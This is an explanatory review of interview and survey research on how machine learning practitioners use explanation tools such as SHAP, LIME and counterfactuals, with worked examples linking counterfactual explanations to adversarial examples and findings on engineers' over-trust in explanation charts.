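# How machine learning teams use explanation and failure-discovery tools: what interviews and surveys show

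## What are explanation and failure-discovery tools, and how is their use studied?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. A developer collects past cases, chooses a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and runs an algorithm that sets the weights so that the outputs fit the cases. This replaces writing rules by hand for tasks such as approving a loan or recognising a face. The resulting model takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a score or a label. Reading the weights seldom helps people understand why a model gave a particular output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. It had 941 weights, while large models have millions or more.

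An explanation tool gives information about why a model produced an output or how the model behaves in general. A failure-discovery tool, which may be software or only a procedure, helps a person find inputs, or groups of inputs, on which the model behaves wrongly. Many potential users of these tools are practitioners, meaning the data scientists, engineers and testers who build, test and run machine learning systems as a job. Since 2019, researchers have interviewed and surveyed practitioners about how they use these tools.

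### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is local if it concerns one output for one input, and global if it describes the model as a whole. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) uses this distinction. The explanations below are all local.

A feature is one item of the input, such as a loan applicant's income. Feature attribution gives each feature a score for its influence on one output. For example, a loan officer might see that a low income lowered an applicant's total by three points. These scores are easy to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a feature's contribution as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, provided the features vary independently.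 If income has a weight of 3 and the applicant earns one unit less than average, income contributes −3.

Most models are not linear, and in them the effect of one feature depends on the others. For example, a lender's model might award 10 points only to people who have both a permanent job and a settled address. If the job is counted first, it adds nothing and the address then adds 10. If the order is reversed, the job gets all 10 points. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders, which gives each feature 5 points here. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: the scores sum to the model's output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's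 contribution.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with every feature and passes a million at twenty, so practical tools approximate them. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, handles a missing feature by averaging the model's output over values the feature might have had. The usual shortcuts assume that features vary independently, but some, such as income and savings, plainly do not. A Shapley score therefore depends on assumptions that can't be seen from the score alone.

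A saliency map shows feature attribution for an image as a heatmap over its pixels. One company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted to detect facial expressions in video of drivers. When the model reported a smile, the company's engineers expected the heatmap to highlight the driver's mouth.

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different output. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. Partly by design, the explanation reveals nothing about the inside of the model. It is meant to help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, since a smaller loan or a longer credit history might also have changed the decision.

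### Failures, bugs and ways to look for them

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, borrow software engineering's distinction between failures and bugs, which is easy to overlook in machine learning. A failure is wrong behaviour that someone can observe, and a bug is the cause that needs correcting. In ordinary software the bug is in the code, but in machine learning it may be in the training data, the model's design or the way the developer trained it, even when the code is correct.

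A photo classifier shows the difference between a failure and a bug. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that did very well at recognising horses in a public collection of 9,963 images. Its heatmaps were hottest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the evidence for "horse" weakened sharply. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse". The mislabelled Ferrari is the failure, and the tags in the training pictures are the bug. Test accuracy had revealed neither. A developer who added that one Ferrari to the training data, correctly labelled, might fix the failure without removing the bug.

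Whether something counts as a failure depends on what the model is for. The company with the driver videos also trained a detector for raised cheeks, which also relied on the mouth because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. According to Bhatt and colleagues, the company accepted this in the smile detector but considered it a fault in the cheek detector. Balayn and colleagues also point out that no model is completely accurate, so somebody has to decide which measure, threshold and test data separate an acceptable model from a failing one.

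Practitioners have several ways to search.

- **Error analysis** starts from known mistakes. A practitioner gathers the inputs that the model got wrong and looks for what they have in common, and might discover, say, that a skin-cancer model errs mostly on dark skin.
- **A behavioural test** starts from a requirement. The tester states in advance what the model should do with a chosen input, much as programmers test ordinary software. Swapping one first name for another in a restaurant review, for instance, should not turn the review from positive to negative.
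- **Adversarial testing** measures a model by attacking it. A program changes an input slightly and on purpose until the model gets it wrong; the changed input is an adversarial example. The smaller the change that succeeds, the less robust the model. Some of the companies in the 2020 interviews already attacked their own models this way.
- **Red teaming** is an organised attempt, by people or programs, to make a system misbehave so that its developer can respond. Testers might spend a week trying to talk a shop's chatbot into revealing another customer's address.

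Attack-based diagnosis extends adversarial testing by using the results of attacks to find which fault in the model or its data needs correcting. A robustness score alone may show only that the model is weak.

### When an attack and an explanation are the same calculation

Attacks can serve diagnosis partly because of a piece of mathematics that they share with explanations. Write x for the original input, f(x) for the model's decision about it, c for a changed input and d(x, c) for the distance between the two. Then solve:

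minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

Bhatt and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as the nearest input that gets a different decision, and note that its formula matches the one for adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues had already described the smallest image change that changes a classifier's decision as "a counterfactual by a different name".

A loan model with two features illustrates this. Let a be yearly income in units of €20,000 and b be savings in units of €10,000, and suppose the bank approves a loan when 3a + 4b − 10 > 0. An applicant with an income of €20,000 and savings of €10,000 is the point (1, 1). The score is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so the bank refuses.

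The points that score zero form a straight line, the decision boundary. The shortest path from the applicant to this line is perpendicular to it, in the direction of the weights, (3, 4). The weight vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit moved in that direction raises the score by 5. The applicant's score must rise by 3, so the boundary is 3/5 = 0.6 away. The step is 0.6 × (3/5, 4/5) = (0.36, 0.48), and it ends at (1.36, 1.48), where the score is 4.08 + 5.92 − 10 = 0.

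Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this same step to attack image classifiers. A score of zero still fails the bank's test, which requires more than zero, so their method lengthens the final step by 2%, which would bring the applicant's score to 0.06. For a neural network, whose boundary curves, DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current input, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that on models that are linear near the input, DeepFool and the counterfactual method of Wachter's group return the same point under certain settings. With other settings the points can differ, and they proved a limit on how much.

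An applicant could take the result as advice and raise income by €7,200, to €27,200, and savings by €4,800, to €14,800. The applicant could also use it to evade the bank's test by simply putting those two figures on the form, and could back up the savings figure by borrowing €4,800 from a relative for the week in which the bank looks at the account. The two uses differ in whether the applicant becomes more likely to repay, which the arithmetic does not show. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses this difference to define improvement as changing both the decision and the truth that the decision is supposed to track, and gaming as changing the decision alone. Gaming need not involve a lie. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives the example of people who change how they spend on different credit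 cards without changing their real loan-worthiness.

People applying to a lender may choose between gaming their score and making real improvements. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume that gaming costs less and that improvement tends to raise the score further. In their model, a firm that anticipates this choice sets a stricter threshold, which leads more applicants to improve.

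Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two terms should be kept separate because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that is always right, for example, would have no adversarial examples, but one could still find the nearest picture that it would label a 9 instead of a 3, and that picture would be a good counterfactual. The boundary between the terms is still not settled. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which reuses counterfactuals as adversarial examples while a model is learning, defines an attack by how imperceptible the change is and does not require misclassification. Freiesleben's criterion is more useful for diagnosis, since applying it requires specifying the correct answer.

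An engineer at the bank would read (1.36, 1.48) as a test case and ask whether a person with €27,200 in income and €14,800 in savings should get this loan. If the bank's credit experts say no, the engineer has found a failure but not the bug that caused it, which could be a skewed sample of past loans or a missing feature such as existing debt.

The answer also depends heavily on how one measures distance. The example used straight-line distance, which spreads the change over both features. If distance is instead the sum of the separate changes, the smallest change leaves income alone and raises savings by 0.75, to €17,500; the earlier change to both features would total 0.84. Wachter and colleagues prefer this second type of distance for explanations because a person can understand one changed figure more easily than many. They note that the literature on attacks mostly favoured small changes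 to many variables. Using their law-school network, they computed what would bring the predicted grade down to the average for a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39. An unscaled distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4, while scaling each variable by its spread gave 3.0 and 34. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) treats distance as the effort and resources that the change would take in the real world. This definition suits advice to a loan applicant much better than changes to an image's pixels.

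The smallest change to a photograph that alters a model's decision is usually too small for the eye to detect. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, observe that standard methods for generating counterfactual images are prone to produce adversarial examples. These images are close to the original and flip the label, but *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) objects that they lack plausibility because they alter nothing that a person would recognise as a reason. Tools that explain image models therefore add a condition, such as requiring the result to resemble real images.

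### How researchers study use

In an interview, practitioners describe what they remember doing and how they explain it, and the researcher can follow up on an odd answer. Bhatt and colleagues asked, among other things, which types of explanation an organisation had used and who the explanations were for. Interviewers can also set a task. Balayn and colleagues gave practitioners a hypothetical image model and asked them to decide whether to deploy it or deal with its failures. This shows how practitioners reason as they work, though the model is not their own.

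In a contextual inquiry, a researcher watches people work with a tool and asks questions along the way. This can capture hesitations and misreadings that users would not think to report. With a questionnaire, researchers ask many people the same fixed questions and learn how common each answer is, but usually little about the reasons. None of these methods is enough on its own to establish that a team's practice changed.

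It helps to ask three separate questions about any such study: whether practitioners use the tool, whether it reveals a fault, and whether anyone then fixes the fault. In the horse example, using the tool meant running the heatmaps. Revealing the fault also required cutting out the tag and pasting it onto the Ferrari to check that the heatmap was right. Fixing it would mean cleaning the pictures, retraining the model and confirming that it now classifies a tagged car as a car.

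A team that uses a tool does not necessarily find a fault with it, and a team that finds a fault does not necessarily fix it. A bank may compute Shapley values for every loan model because its audit procedure requires them, and never find a fault. A team may find the source tags but release the model anyway because its customers don't need it to recognize horses. Faults can also be fixed without the tool, as when a customer complains and an engineer repairs the data. A survey that counts a tool's users therefore measures only use, and a count of repaired faults is little evidence of the tool's value unless someone recorded how each fault was found.

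## Who uses explanations of deployed models, and for what?

Bhatt and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in practice, explanations of deployed models went mostly to engineers. Other people may want explanations too, for different reasons. At a bank, for example, the engineers who build a loan model may want to know whether it works for sensible reasons, the loan officers who act on its scores may want to know when to overrule it, and a rejected applicant may want to know why they were rejected. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives applicants a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions about them.

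### Two sets of interviews in 2020

Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led about twenty of the interviews. It spoke to data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and asked what problems they had and whether explanations would help.

Most of the data scientists struggled to work out why a model performed poorly on certain inputs. They also wanted to know which features they could drop, and one with 60 features wondered whether five would work as well. Others worried about drift, where the data a model receives after release gradually becomes less like the data it learned from. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted but wanted to compare that with how much the model relied on it, since drift in a feature the model barely uses does little harm. One company needed to give customers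 reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another had to answer customer complaints. In finance, where internal risk and legal teams must review every deployed model, data scientists hoped to check that small changes in the input did not cause unexpectedly large changes in the output.

These answers describe how people hoped to use explanations. To learn about actual use, the researchers interviewed about thirty people at about twenty other organisations. Around half of these organisations were companies, and most belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI. About a third of the interviewees were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised industry. Members of the Partnership probably use explanations more than most organisations do, so the interviews can't show how common the practice was.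 They are better evidence of who the explanations were for, because these organisations had more reason than most to explain decisions to the public and still seldom did.

Feature attribution was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. No interviewee reported deploying a global explanation, though some studied them in research. Bhatt and colleagues list eight of the deployed uses:

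| Purpose of the model | Type of explanation | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Assessing insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Detecting malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Distributing cash | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Detecting smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Classifying the sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
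| Checking Medicare applications | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers |
| Detecting objects in images | Adversarial example | Quality-assurance engineers |

Five of the eight are for engineers, and the other three are for professionals who act on the model's output. None are for borrowers, policyholders or people who post reviews. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that explanations do not reach end users, but they define an end user as anyone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision with it, which would include a loan officer. Their conclusion holds only for the people whom the decisions affect.

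### Credit, driver video, Medicare and insurance

One organisation in the study helps lenders explain their credit models. A lender's data scientists train the model until it is accurate enough, risk analysts stress-test it, and the people who will use it compare its outputs with their own judgement. The organisation then computes Shapley values, and before launch the analysts check that the model relies on the features a person would use for the same task.

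The organisation converts the values into shares to make them easier to read. Suppose that age scores 5.5, income −3 and existing debt 1.5. Their absolute values add up to 10, so age accounts for 55% of the total, income for 30% and debt for 15%. The organisation also records whether each share is positive or negative. The lender's customer support staff could use these figures to answer a borrower. The organisation gave the example of a decision that depended 55% on the customer's age, which a lender might hesitate to put in a letter. The organisation did not yet show borrowers the explanations as the reasons for a decision, but it hoped to eventually.

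This organisation had also tried LIME, which explains one output by running the model on random variations of the input and fitting a simple linear model to the results. LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition. Because the variations are random, a second run can give different scores.

Engineers at the company that analysed video of drivers could study the heatmaps for a small set of videos and work out when the model reported a smile that was not there. They could not do this for 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps did not help, because the same pixel may show a forehead in one frame and a window in the next, whereas an average of Shapley values for income still describes income. The company considered sorting the heatmaps into clusters, but people would have had to label each cluster by hand. To detect drowsiness, it instead uses separate complex models to look for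 signs such as closed eyes and yawns, and a simple model to combine the signs, so that an engineer can see which of them decided the result.

Another organisation wanted to find errors in applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, and to tell applicants how to correct them. A counterfactual explanation suits this purpose because it finds the nearest input with a different result. But it may suggest a change the applicant cannot make, such as being five years older. The organisation therefore used its training data to steer the search towards realistic cases, and built an interface in which experts could rule out impossible changes. It had to replace a slow search method with a faster one. Engineers also averaged the distances between the original inputs and their counterfactuals to compare the robustness of different models.

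The insurance case involved a type of explanation that points to training data. An insurer wanted to tell drivers why their premiums might rise by showing them which past drivers had most influenced the prediction. It used influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on one case would change if a training case counted for slightly more. For a driver x and a past driver z, the estimate is:

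influence(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's error on a case, and ∇L lists how that error would respond to a small change in each weight. H is a table of second derivatives, with a row and a column for every weight. Even for the 941-weight network that predicted law students' grades, H would have 885,481 entries, and the calculation requires inverting it. The insurer found the calculation too slow for providing explanations to customers.

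Even when the insurer waited for the results, they were disappointing, because the most influential past drivers were often outliers whose unusual records affected everyone's predictions. Customers therefore got explanations about people who were nothing like them. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for tracing an output to training data, but only one had deployed them.

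### Why the people affected saw no explanations

Slow computation was one obstacle, and it made real-time explanations difficult for other organisations too. Three organisations raised privacy as another, because an outsider who collects enough explanations may be able to reconstruct parts of the model or learn something about the people in its training data. The insurer's plan is an example of this risk, since an explanation that consists of similar drivers contains other customers' records.

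A deeper difficulty was that organisations judged explanations by whether they agreed with experts. When a Shapley value conflicts with a loan officer's view of what matters, the tool may be wrong, the officer may be wrong, or the tool may be accurately describing a model that relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern in the data that doesn't reflect cause and effect. An explanation that reveals such a pattern can help an engineer find a problem in the model, but an applicant who took it as advice might only learn to game the score. Some organisations therefore had experts check explanations before anyone else saw them.

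Many organisations also had not decided what their explanations were for. One research scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and that in some places it had become a formality. Faster computers would reduce the delays but would not settle what explanations are for or resolve the disagreements with experts.

### Colleagues who are not engineers

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) found a wider audience inside companies, based on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies. It sorts the people around a model into three roles. Builders design and train the model. Breakers know the subject, the product or the law, and look for faults in it. Consumers use the model's output to make decisions, and are often employees of the company that built it.

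Some teams explained their models partly to get permission from colleagues, and in banks this could begin before a model existed. A data engineer at a major bank said that data scientists and compliance staff chose features together so that they could convince a risk officer that the model was necessary and would not introduce bias. Some teams in heavily regulated industries documented what each feature meant and why using it posed no legal risk. One practitioner who had spent years winning the confidence of internal auditors found that they then gave him more freedom to choose types of model.

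Consumers of a model's predictions wanted reasons they could act on. When a bank refused a business loan, its sales representatives were often keener than the customer to know why, because they hoped to turn the refusal into an approval. Doctors who used a model to plan lung cancer treatment almost always asked for an explanation. A data scientist at another healthcare company had learned from doctors that a ranking of 200 features was useless; they wanted the model to address the five things they always looked at. An engineer who stops an oil pump because a model predicts a failure has to justify the cost to a manager, and so needs to know which factor led to the prediction.

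Some models were used mainly for their explanations. A data scientist at a social media company had built a model that predicted which users would return, but cared less about the predictions than about which features of the service were associated with users returning.

The two studies from 2020 are compatible. Hong and colleagues recruited people who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate model results to others, and they counted meetings, charts and the choice of simple features as interpretability work. Bhatt and colleagues focused on tools that explain single outputs. Many of the practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed had tried SHAP and LIME but were often uneasy about them, and much of what these practitioners told their colleagues came from other sources.

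Professionals outside engineering sometimes use the tools themselves. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people in healthcare and policy who regularly worked with explanations and had all used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Fourteen were both doctors and researchers, and they used explanations to understand models that diagnose diseases from diabetes to rare cancers. The study selected people who already used explanations, so it shows that some doctors use them but not how many.

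### Has explanation become routine?

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of change in how teams explain models. It reviews 161 studies of practitioners, published by August 2025, on responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency, safety and related concerns. In studies from before 2022, team members typically improvised their explanations without clear guidance or support from the organisation, and many participants had never heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them. Studies published since 2023 more often describe explanation as planned and repeatable.

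The newer studies include organisations that set explicit goals for transparency and audit their own models against them. In healthcare and finance, practitioners are more often assigned to design explanations with experts in the field. Designers and programme managers coordinate some of the work and pass on what users find confusing. Practitioners also adapt SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter to a particular audience, whereas earlier users used the output unchanged.

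This is good evidence that explanation has become a more established part of some people's jobs, but weaker evidence about how much practice changed, because the earlier and later studies mostly interviewed different people at different companies, and interviews far outnumbered direct observation. One study in the review returned to the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, which is a much broader matter than the use of explanations.

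Deng and colleagues cite *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) as evidence of the change, but its interviews also show that the change was incomplete. Habiba and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. According to Deng and colleagues, these practitioners described formal requirements for explanation from regulators, clients, risk management and company ethics policies. Habiba and colleagues themselves conclude that industry has no standard framework for meeting such needs. These findings are compatible, because a contract may require an explanation even if nobody has agreed on what a good one contains.

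The practitioners in these interviews often used SHAP and LIME to understand models themselves, and made something tailored for other audiences. Four said the end user needs to understand how a system reached its result. Three, including one of those four, described explanation as a debugging tool for developers. One pointed out that a business leader still has to approve the decision, so that leader is also an audience. One of the difficulties practitioners mentioned most was communicating with people who had no technical background.

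Studies that did not seek out users of explanations are less encouraging. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) covers 42 interviews about quality problems in general. Only one practitioner reported using explanation techniques in production to make a system more trustworthy. Others had tried the tools and come to distrust the results, and four said people without machine learning knowledge found the output hard to interpret.

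Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*. The interviews covered recommender systems, the models that choose which articles to show a reader. Seven of the nine organisations personalised at least some of their recommendations, but none said it used explanation algorithms for any purpose. One product manager thought the engineers "probably use everything" when debugging, but did not know.

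These teams did try to understand their models, mostly by hand. Engineers at one organisation picked a few users and checked what the system recommended to them. Engineers at another looked at a reader's past behaviour and the behaviour of similar readers. A third team converted all its scores to a scale from 0 to 1 so colleagues could tell a high score from a low one.

Three of the organisations had built dashboards that show editors what the recommender is doing. On one, an editor who expected an article to do well with young readers could see from the data that it had not. Another team reviewed recommendations with editors to catch unsuitable pairings. Its system had linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors objected that the link might be inappropriate. They could see this problem by looking at the two articles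 side by side, without Shapley values.

These findings may differ from those of Deng and colleagues as much because of how participants were recruited as because of when the studies were done. Researchers who look for people experienced in explanation find organised work on it, while those who start from an industry or from quality problems find much less. Explanation has probably become routine in some regulated and specialised teams, but not across machine learning.

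### What regulation and customers have changed

Legal duties and wary clients are the clearest reasons for teams to explain models to non-engineers. Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining models that process language. Five or six were academics (the paper gives both figures), and the rest worked in industry. SHAP was the most common tool, with eight users, followed by LIME with seven.

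Most of these interviewees used explanations mainly to justify outputs, either to win the trust of users and clients or to comply with rules. They mentioned debugging less often. Seven, including people working on finance, medicine and matching résumés to jobs, said explanation had been a main requirement in their work, and five had treated it as an additional feature. A consultant said some clients feared models that came without explanations, and that providing explanations removed an obstacle to adoption. In insurance, explanations helped people understand why a model accepted or rejected a claim.

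Eleven of the 15 participants said their methods were insufficient for their goals. They still complained of delays, five years after Bhatt and colleagues reported the same problem, and found the usual methods impractical for large language models because of the models' size. Explanations that made sense to engineers could be meaningless to clients. Practitioners in industry also had trouble working out what the EU AI Act required of them.

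A more recent survey suggests that compliance is still an uncommon reason for using explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could choose several goals. About 59% wanted to increase trust, the same share wanted to understand patterns in data, and 53% wanted to debug a model. Only three people (9%) mentioned compliance with regulations. The sample is small and mixes researchers with practitioners, so we can't tell from it how common compliance work is in regulated firms.

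The survey shows that feature attribution is still the most widely used kind of explanation. 71% of respondents had used it, through 16 different techniques. 44% reported difficulty explaining the results to end users, and 38% reported difficulty fitting explanations into their workflow. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. However, 76% of their own respondents said the methods had helped at least moderately, although people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer.

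Regulation can also lead a team away from explanation tools. One practitioner in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* faced regulatory constraints and chose a model simple enough to understand directly, instead of explaining a complex one afterwards. Counting SHAP users would miss cases like this, where regulation increases the demand for explanations.

Organisations have less reason to explain anything to the public when customers don't press them to. An engineer in the news study recalled that only one person, a student interested in the subject, had asked about the recommender in its first year. A data scientist at another organisation said the team discussed explanations for readers about twice a year but saw no business advantage in them. Some staff feared that explanations would provoke complaints or that outsiders would manipulate them. Others were willing to try,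 and one organisation already gave readers generic reasons such as their location. They had put off more ambitious versions because of other priorities, lack of time or problems with their data systems. Kareem and colleagues found that these organisations mostly invested in tools for their own staff, much as organisations had in 2020.

### Figures from British finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of financial firms by two regulators, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% used AI, and 81% of those, or roughly 70 firms, used some method of explanation. More than half of the firms used at least three methods. The most popular were feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%).

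Shapley values were still prominent four years after Bhatt and colleagues' study. Feature importance here means an overall ranking of the features in a model. This is a global explanation, and no interviewee in 2020 had reported deploying one. The difference may reflect a real change, or it may come from how the question was worded. The most common type of model in the survey was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Standard software for it produces such a ranking with almost no extra work, so a firm could report using feature importance without having built anything for the purpose.

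The 81% is also a share of firms, so a bank that explains one model out of fifty counts as much as a bank that explains all fifty. The figure doesn't show whether the people reading the explanations are engineers, auditors, loan officers or customers. Firms were answering their own regulators, so they had some incentive to report good practice. The survey is strong evidence that explanation tools are now widespread in British finance, but it is hardly any evidence that borrowers see the results.

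Even with explanation tools in use, 46% of firms that used AI or planned to reported only a partial understanding of the technology they had, while 34% reported a complete one. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than their own. Suppliers accounted for a third of all uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022.

The regulators' next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October. Adoption had reached 86%, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these suppliers' systems in depth, and 81%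 relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire.

A bank can compute Shapley values for a supplier's model if the supplier lets it run the model on enough altered inputs. But the bank usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so if the explanation points to a fault, it has to ask the supplier to find and correct the cause.

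## Do engineers trust explanations more than they should?

Many engineers trust explanations more than they should, judging by two studies in which researchers planted faults in a dataset and gave practitioners explanation tools. Over-trust means relying on a tool's output more than its accuracy, or the user's understanding of it, justifies. To measure it, researchers have to compare people's conclusions with a correct answer. Some findings come from such comparisons, while others rest on what people said about their own trust or habits.

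### Eleven data scientists and six planted problems

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what commonly goes wrong when they build and evaluate models. The interviewees described six problems, five of them in the data. The researchers then built all six into a practical task and watched eleven data scientists work through it.

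The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant used one of two tools, chosen at random. Six people had a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to read directly because it gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

Since f₁ depends only on age, a chart of f₁ shows everything age contributes to any prediction. The other five participants used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees, in which the effect of age can depend on other features. Both models were about 90% accurate.

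Participants had a tutorial and charts covering the whole model, single features and single predictions. They answered ten questions, six of them aimed at the planted problems.

| Problem | Form it took in the task | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | Would a model trained on 1994 data work today? | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug from | Suggest improvements from 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
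| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours in bands such as 30–60 and 60–90 | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed separately | 1 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing a problem. The question about 1994 data was also worded so that it nearly identified the problem. The last four problems in the table were hidden in the data, and participants noticed something in 11 of 44 cases. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

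With the missing ages, a participant could be misled by a chart that described the model accurately. Suppose that 100 people in a dataset really are 38 and that 30 of them are high earners. If a developer adds 100 high earners of unknown age and records them all as 38, the share of high earners at that age rises from 30% to 65%. The model learns the inflated share, and the age chart correctly shows a spike at 38, even though only 30% of the people who really are 38 are high earners.

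Everyone in this study used a tool for the task, so the study can't show whether the tools caused the oversights or whether data scientists would miss three quarters of such faults whatever they used.

### What 197 people made of the charts

Kaur and colleagues then ran a survey with the same data, models and tools. They received 253 responses and kept 197 after removing gibberish and copied text. About half of the participants saw genuine charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

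Some questions had a correct answer that participants could read off a chart, such as which feature ranked third. People using the GAM answered these more accurately than people using SHAP, and with less mental effort. Participants also had to explain in their own words what the axes meant. Every chart had one axis showing a score, and hardly anyone could say what it was:

| Chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Wrong |
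|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Single feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

This was a demanding test, because defining a Shapley value in writing is harder than seeing which bar is longest, and some people who repeated the title may have known more than they wrote. But about half gave wrong answers, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or for the correct answers in the data.

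About two thirds of participants nevertheless rated the model as more ready than not for deployment. Most relied on intuition, saying the performance figures looked like those of models they had released before. Some said they would persuade a customer by asking the customer to trust their judgement. Others found the charts themselves reassuring. One sceptic asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" and another refused to deploy anything without an overall test score.

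Unlike a planted fault, a deployment rating has no correct answer, and these ratings had no consequences. The scrambled charts are better evidence. If people had based their decision on the explanations, nonsensical ones should have made them less willing to deploy. The scrambled charts lowered their confidence that the model was reasonable but made no detectable difference to their deployment ratings. With roughly 50 people in each group, the survey could have missed a small difference.

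Experience helped only a little. People who had used machine learning for longer were less confident in the explanations, but the correlation was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in confidence. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years' experience looked at scrambled charts and saw nothing wrong.

### Misreading, not checking and confirming

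Kaur and colleagues inferred over-trust from missed faults, high confidence and participants' comments, taken together. They did not base the claim on the study's standard trust questionnaire. The eleven data scientists averaged 3.7 on it before using the tools and 3.9 afterwards, and the group was too small for that change to mean much. The participants' comments show several different mistakes, which would need different remedies.

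One SHAP user did not fully understand the scores but assumed that the developers had a good reason for showing them. Many people did not notice that the axes of different charts had different ranges, so they misjudged how much each feature contributed. Clearer labels or better training might prevent such errors.

Other people read a chart correctly but did not check why it showed what it did. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person needed to look at the records of the 38-year-olds, and a clearer label would not have helped. Another participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

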